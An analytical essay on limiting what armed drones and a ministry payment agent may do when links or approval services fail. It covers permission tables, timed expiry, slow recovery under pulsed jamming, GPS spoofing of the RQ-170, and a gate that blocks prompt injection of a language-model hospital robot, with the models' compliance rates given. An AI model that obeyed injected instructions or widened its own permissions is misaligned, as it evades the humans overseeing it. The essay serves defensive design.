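Suppose a commander has approved a drone strike on one vehicle, and jamming then cuts the drone's communications link. For each action the drone might take next, its designers need to know whether anyone could undo a mistake, and what the drone cannot find out while it is cut off.

| Action | Can a mistake be undone? | What the drone cannot find out | Permission |
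|---|---|---|---|
| Fly and avoid obstacles | Usually | Whether headquarters has closed any airspace | Yes, inside a preset area |
| Film and record | Yes | Nothing it needs | Yes |
| Keep following the vehicle | Yes | Whether anyone still wants it followed | Yes, while it has fuel to get home |
| Relay data to nearby units | No, because a signal can reveal its position | Whether the data is still worth the risk | Short bursts at set times |
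| Return to base | Usually | Whether the base is still safe | Yes, if it can trust its position |
| Strike the approved vehicle | No | Whether the commander has called off the strike | Only if the commander allowed for a lost link |
| Choose a new target | No | Whether anyone would approve it | No |
| Widen its own permissions | Not once it has acted on them | Whether anyone would agree | No |

The hardest case is the strike on the approved vehicle, where only the commander's current wishes are uncertain. The risk depends on how often commanders change their minds. Suppose they call off 6% of strikes during the ten minutes an approval lasts, at a steady rate. If the link fails just after the approval, a drone that fires one minute later has about a 0.6% chance of carrying out a strike the commander no longer wants. If it fires after nine minutes, the chance is about 5.4%.

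A commander could set two time limits on the same approval, such as ten minutes with a working link and two minutes without one. The calculation behind these limits assumes that the jamming is unrelated to the reason for calling off the strike. But an enemy who wanted the drone to hit an ambulance, perhaps for propaganda, could start jamming as the ambulance pulled up.

The drone should also lose permission to strike if it loses sight of the vehicle. If a truck passes behind a warehouse and a similar truck comes out, the commander's approval doesn't cover the second truck, and the drone can't check with anyone.

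A missile already in the air needs a different rule. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that stopping immediately can be unsafe for a robot that is balancing, supporting a person or holding something hazardous. A guided missile likewise still comes down somewhere if the drone stops guiding it. The drone should keep guiding it to the approved vehicle or, if that is no longer permitted, to empty ground that the commander chose beforehand.

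The Pentagon's 2023 directive dropped the earlier explicit ban on engaging new targets after a system loses its link, but the Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) contains similar advice. It also recommends that approvals of earlier targets expire after a time suited to the mission. However, the guide predates the directive, and it lets programs depart from its advice if they document their reasons.

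The enforcement point, rather than the drone's AI, should ensure that the drone follows the table. *The Controllability Trap* (2026) proposes five levels of response for military AI agents as the quality of human control declines. When the control-quality score falls below 0.4, software outside the agent removes some of the agent's tools. On the drone, the enforcement point would disconnect the weapon-release circuit when the link failed, and reconnect it only for a strike that the commander had approved for those conditions.

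### Should permissions shrink with time?

The longer a drone is out of contact, the more may have changed without its knowledge. Campbell (2026), in *Tactical Edge Triad Architecture*, proposes a schedule that reduces permissions in steps after the last successful verification:

- Up to 24 hours: every action authorized before the mission.
- 24 to 48 hours: sensing, classifying and reporting, but no recommendations to attack.
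- 48 to 72 hours: passive sensing and status reports.
- After 72 hours: self-preservation and a locator beacon.

Before the mission, the people responsible for command, law and safety sign the limits, and nobody can change them while the machine is disconnected.

Elapsed time is a crude substitute for knowing what has changed, because an ambulance can arrive in the first minute. The default steps are also far too long for some missions. The surveillance drones in one of Campbell's two examples fly for 8 to 12 hours, so they would land before losing a single permission. Campbell makes the thresholds adjustable, and minutes would make more sense than hours for an armed drone. The design has no prototype yet, and its processing times are projections.

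The schedule also depends on the drone's clock. If a failed battery resets the clock to a date before the mission began, Campbell's design treats this as possible tampering and cuts the drone's authority to zero. This guards against someone deliberately turning the clock back, but it also ends autonomous operation and switches the drone to manual control if that is available, which it isn't when the link is down. Unlike a ground sensor, an aircraft can't safely switch itself off in flight, so it would need permission to keep flying or land even with a broken clock.

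### Permissions for the payment agent

The finance ministry can divide its payment agent's work in the same way. While the approval service is down, the agent can keep reading invoices, matching them to orders and preparing payments, because an official can delete a bad draft later. The agent should not pay a new supplier or accept new bank details for an existing one. Those are the requests a thief would most likely send, and the ministry might never get the money back.

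Some payments can go ahead if an official has approved them in advance. The official might list the hospital's fuel supplier, the supplier's bank account and a maximum sum. The agent would still lack some information, such as whether another office had already paid the bill, so the list should cover only payments that would do no serious harm if made twice.

The ministry should set its ceiling per week or month, not per outage. If the agent may pay out $50,000 in each outage, a dishonest supplier on the list who can cause ten short outages in a week could collect $500,000. A weekly ceiling of $50,000 would limit the week's loss to that amount, however often the service failed.

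*Making Agents More Consistent* (2026) proposes that a software agent can lose autonomy without anyone's authorization, but that a human must authorize each increase. The gateway could thus switch the payment agent to its restricted list as soon as the approval service stopped responding, without waiting for a human.

### What drones do when the link drops

Many drones are already preset to circle and wait, fly home, or land when they lose their link. Circling gives the link a chance to recover, but it uses fuel and makes the drone easier to shoot down. Flying home can lead the enemy to the launch site. Landing avoids a crash in a populated area but may let whoever is nearby take the drone.

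The Department of Defense's 2021 guide describes how such responses can go wrong. A drone with no return points in its navigation software may keep flying until it is out of range. An unmanned boat whose steering cable snapped went into its preset safe state and spun in circles until it ran out of fuel. The guide suggests that a remote shutoff would have been better, although that would have needed a working link. It also recommends that machines distinguish an expected loss of contact from an unexpected one. For example, a drone shouldn't turn for home each time it passes behind a mountain on its planned route.

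The link can also fail while an order is in progress. In another of the guide's examples, a drone has live weapons and a command to fire, then loses its link and heads for base as instructed. If contact returns on the way, the drone could try to finish the old command. The guide recommends that the drone and its weapons return to a planned state, and that designers limit how long undelivered messages remain valid. Without that limit, an order to fire might arrive twenty minutes late, when the drone is over a different road.

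In December 2011, an RQ-170 Sentinel, a secret American surveillance drone, came down in Iran. Iran displayed it on television, apparently almost intact. An Iranian engineer told The Christian Science Monitor that specialists had jammed the drone's communications link, which put it on autopilot, and had then sent it false satellite navigation signals so that it landed in Iran as though it had reached its base in Afghanistan. American officials said that the operators had lost control of the drone and blamed a malfunction.

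Neither account is proven. Military navigation signals are encrypted, which makes them hard to fake, although jamming them might force some receivers to rely on unencrypted civilian signals. In 2012, researchers from the University of Texas used false civilian signals to take over a small helicopter drone. This shows that the method can work on some aircraft, but not that Iran used it on this one. A malfunction could also explain the loss, though it is less clear how an out-of-control aircraft would have come down in such good condition.

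Even if the Iranian account is false, it describes a real weakness in returning home automatically. Jamming the link triggers a predictable flight that depends on navigation signals an enemy may also be able to fake. The table therefore allows the drone to return only if its position data is reliable. The drone could check this by comparing satellite navigation with its motion sensors and with pictures of the ground. If they disagreed, it might do better to climb or circle than to fly toward what could be the wrong place.

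### How jamming has changed drones in Ukraine

Drone crews in Ukraine often lose their radio links, so some replace the radio with a thin optical fiber that the drone unreels behind it. Radio jamming doesn't affect signals in the fiber. Russian forces began using such drones on a large scale in 2024, and by 2025 both sides had them. The spool adds weight and limits range, and the fiber can snag or break. But while the fiber is intact, the operator can see the target and call off the attack until the last moment, so the drone doesn't need a degraded mode for jamming.

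The other solution is terminal guidance, in which software steers the drone over the last stretch to a target the operator has picked. Low-flying drones often lose their signal there even without jamming, because hills and buildings block it. Terminal guidance matches the table's case of a strike on an approved vehicle, with a very short time limit. If the software takes control 500 meters from the target and the drone flies at 25 meters per second, nobody can call it back for the last 20 seconds, which leaves little time for the situation to change.

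After Ukraine's raid on Russian bomber bases in June 2025, its security service said that some drones had lost their signal and used AI to continue along planned routes to targets that people had already chosen. The agency had reason to advertise its technology, and outsiders could not verify how many drones did this.

Events in 2026 suggest that many drones still couldn't finish a mission alone. Russia's Molniya drones disappeared from supply routes in one Ukrainian region after the Starlink cutoff, and Ukrainian commanders canceled missions under the Starshield speed cap. Drones that could find and hit their targets unaided would have been affected much less. But this evidence is indirect and mostly concerns interceptors and longer-range drones. It is little help in estimating how many small drones near the front use terminal guidance, which doesn't need a satellite link.

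### When the link comes back

Designers also have to decide when a drone gets its permissions back, and Oktenli warns that an enemy can attack this step. Suppose a drone loses permission to fire because its link and camera have degraded, and the link then returns for a few seconds. If the software reverses what it did when the link failed, full permission returns immediately. An enemy who controls the jammer can then influence when the drone is allowed to fire.

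The gaps also make the drone switch back and forth between permissions, which Oktenli calls permission flapping. A thermostat that turned the heating on just below 20 degrees and off just above it would also switch constantly, so engineers set the two temperatures further apart. Oktenli similarly proposes that weapons lose permissions at once but regain them only after lasting evidence, independent confirmation, new input from an operator, or some combination of these.

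In the timeline below, an enemy jams the drone for 40 seconds at a time with 5-second gaps. Under the quick rule, permission returns with the first good signal. Under the slow rule, it returns after 60 seconds of unbroken contact, provided two sensors still agree on the target and the commander has sent a new approval.

| Time | Jammer | Quick rule | Slow rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00:00 | On | Permission lost | Permission lost |
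| 12:00:40 | Off | Permission back | Still lost, count starts |
| 12:00:45 | On | Permission lost | Still lost, count returns to zero |
| 12:01:25 | Off | Permission back | Still lost, count starts |
| 12:01:30 | On | Permission lost | Still lost, count returns to zero |
| 12:02:10 | Off for good | Permission back | Still lost, count starts |
| 12:03:10 | Off | Unchanged | Permission back |

The quick rule changes the drone's permission six times in just over two minutes, and the slow rule changes it twice in just over three. The slow rule is also safer if the commander called off the strike at 12:00:20. A routine signal might get through in the first gap before the cancellation does. The drone would then have confirmation that its link was working but no notice that its orders had changed. Requiring a new approval prevents this, because the commander won't send one for a cancelled strike.

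Oktenli would also tie any restored permission to the evidence that justified it. If the drone's view of the target, its position estimate or its software version changes before it fires, the drone has to qualify again. Without this rule, a drone could regain permission while watching a truck and then fire on a bus that had since moved into the same spot.

Slow recovery makes intermittent jamming more effective at stopping the drone, a drawback Oktenli doesn't address, although he notes that such jamming can be cheaper than continuous jamming and harder to locate. If the drone needs 60 seconds of unbroken contact before it can fire, a jammer can keep it from ever firing with a one-second pulse every minute, transmitting less than 2% of the time. If the drone could fire as soon as contact returned, the same pulses would block it for only about one second a minute.

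A better rule would treat the link and the sensors separately. A new signed approval is strong evidence on its own and may take only a second to arrive, so the drone needn't wait for a minute of contact. The sensors need longer, because one clear picture is weak evidence that a decoy hasn't fooled them. Designers could require 60 good seconds out of the last 90, so that a single pulse doesn't restart the count. The one-second pulses would leave at least 88 good seconds in any 90, while the jamming in the timeline would leave only about 10.

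Software agents face a similar attack. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (2026) criticizes systems that recover from a violation by automatically loosening their own limits, because an adversary can loosen those limits by repeatedly causing violations. It proposes that the agent instead stop, record what happened and notify a human. *Operationalizing Reconstructive Authority* (2026) likewise has an agent halt when it cannot establish its authority, and resume only through a defined recovery process. These rules suit the payment agent, because an official can go to the computer, which still works. A jammed drone may be unable to notify anyone, so it needs a safe way to wait.

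The checks on reconnection can also take too long. Campbell requires a returning machine to upload its records, verify that nobody has altered its AI model and renew its authority, while people review any departures from the plan. The surveillance drones in Campbell's example have a link for only minutes each hour. If the checks took five minutes and the link lasted three, the drones would never finish them. The drones should probably get their flight and sensing permissions back first and have the full review after landing.

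### A separate set of emergency actions

*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, September 2026) describes a design that separates ordinary work from emergencies for robots that use a language model to plan their movements. In one example, a hospital robot has signed instructions to take medicine to Nurse Station 101. On the way, it reads a notice through its camera that Station 101 is closed and that packages should go to Station 103. The new route is safe, so a system that checks only for collisions and other hazards would allow it, but nobody with authority has changed the destination.

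A gate outside the language model compares each proposed action with the signed mission. In 240 attack trials, two models used as planners proposed 109 actions outside their missions, and the gate rejected them all. Depending on the type of attack, Claude Haiku 4.5 complied in 18% to 20% of trials and Qwen2.5 7B in 60% to 83%. In a separate test, adding the gate did not affect any of the seven legitimate actions, so it does not simply refuse everything.

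If the gate fails or the mission has expired, mission actions are blocked. The robot can keep a small set of emergency actions under a separate policy approved in advance, and each action should be allowed only under narrow conditions. Chepuri and Srivastava suggest stopping, releasing dangerous force, returning to a marked safe place and asking a person for help. They also warn against letting the robot's controller carry out the language model's raw commands when the gate crashes, because a failed check would then give the model full permission.

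This separation would also work for the armed drone, but with different actions, because most winged drones fall if they stop moving, while a hospital robot can stop in a corridor. The emergency set also needs protection from false emergencies, since an attacker who can repeatedly trigger "stop and ask for help" can keep the medicine from arriving. The set is a sensible proposal, but it has no test results behind it because none of the reported trials cut off the gate itself.

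### What do US test rules require?

The Department of Defense manual *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) requires testers of AI-enabled and autonomous systems to combine live systems with simulations to explore failures and learn how well a system works when degraded. Testers must also support ways to return a fielded system to an earlier version or a safer mode if it misbehaves. However, the manual does not yet apply to some of the most relevant systems, those that use generative AI or reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), because test procedures for them are not mature. It may therefore not cover a drone that plans with a language model, though it does cover one that recognizes vehicles with a conventional image classifier.

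The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends deliberately causing network failures, slow responses and crashes to see whether a system degrades gracefully. It also recommends runtime assurance, in which simple, predictable software monitors the autonomous software and can switch the machine to a safe mode. The guidebook acknowledges that it is hard to map every way a complex system can fail and to define the boundary of safe behavior. It isn't binding, and it excludes business software that doesn't physically act, so it would not cover a military version of the payment agent.

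Oktenli points out that these requirements make testers expose weapons to electronic attack but don't explicitly make a weapon's changing permissions a standard measurement. He wants testers to plot those permissions throughout an attack to see whether they shrink at the right moment and whether pulsed jamming restores them too soon.

Such a test takes time but is feasible. To be 95% confident that permission wrongly returns in fewer than one gap in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 gaps without a failure. With the 45-second cycle in the timeline, that would take about 37.5 hours of jamming. But the result would apply only to that pattern of jamming, and an enemy would look for one the testers hadn't tried.

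### How preset limits can go wrong

The people who write the limits may allow too much, as Chepuri and Srivastava found in their own experiment. They meant the robot to return to base only when a trusted sensor showed a low battery, but they left that condition out of the policy. When the planner proposed returning to base, the gate correctly applied the policy as written and allowed it. After they added the condition, the gate rejected the same action. Their mistake was easy to fix because they noticed it in a test. A commander who approved strikes on "military trucks in the valley" but forgot to exclude the road to a refugee camp might learn of the mistake only after a strike had caused casualties.

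An enemy can also learn the limits by watching. If drones always go home after ten minutes without a link, a convoy can hide under trees, jam them for ten minutes and then drive on. A force could vary the wait at random, perhaps between 5 and 20 minutes, but this would make the drones harder for its own troops to predict. Randomly varying what the drones may attack would be dangerous. An enemy can also learn the limits from captured drones, which is one reason Campbell gives each machine only the package for its own platform.

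The degraded mode may also become the normal one. If a drone has a link for three minutes an hour, it spends 95% of its time in degraded mode, so the degraded limits matter far more than the rules for normal operation. A commander whose drones keep returning with unused missiles will be under pressure to widen those limits, first from one vehicle to three, and later to any vehicle of a certain type. A human would authorize every increase, as *Making Agents More Consistent* requires, but the drones could end up choosing most of their own targets.

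A force could watch for this by recording what share of its strikes happen without a working link and how broad each of the commander's approvals was. An officer could review the limits whenever either measure rose. That officer would have to come from outside the unit, because its commander would usually be the one asking for wider limits.
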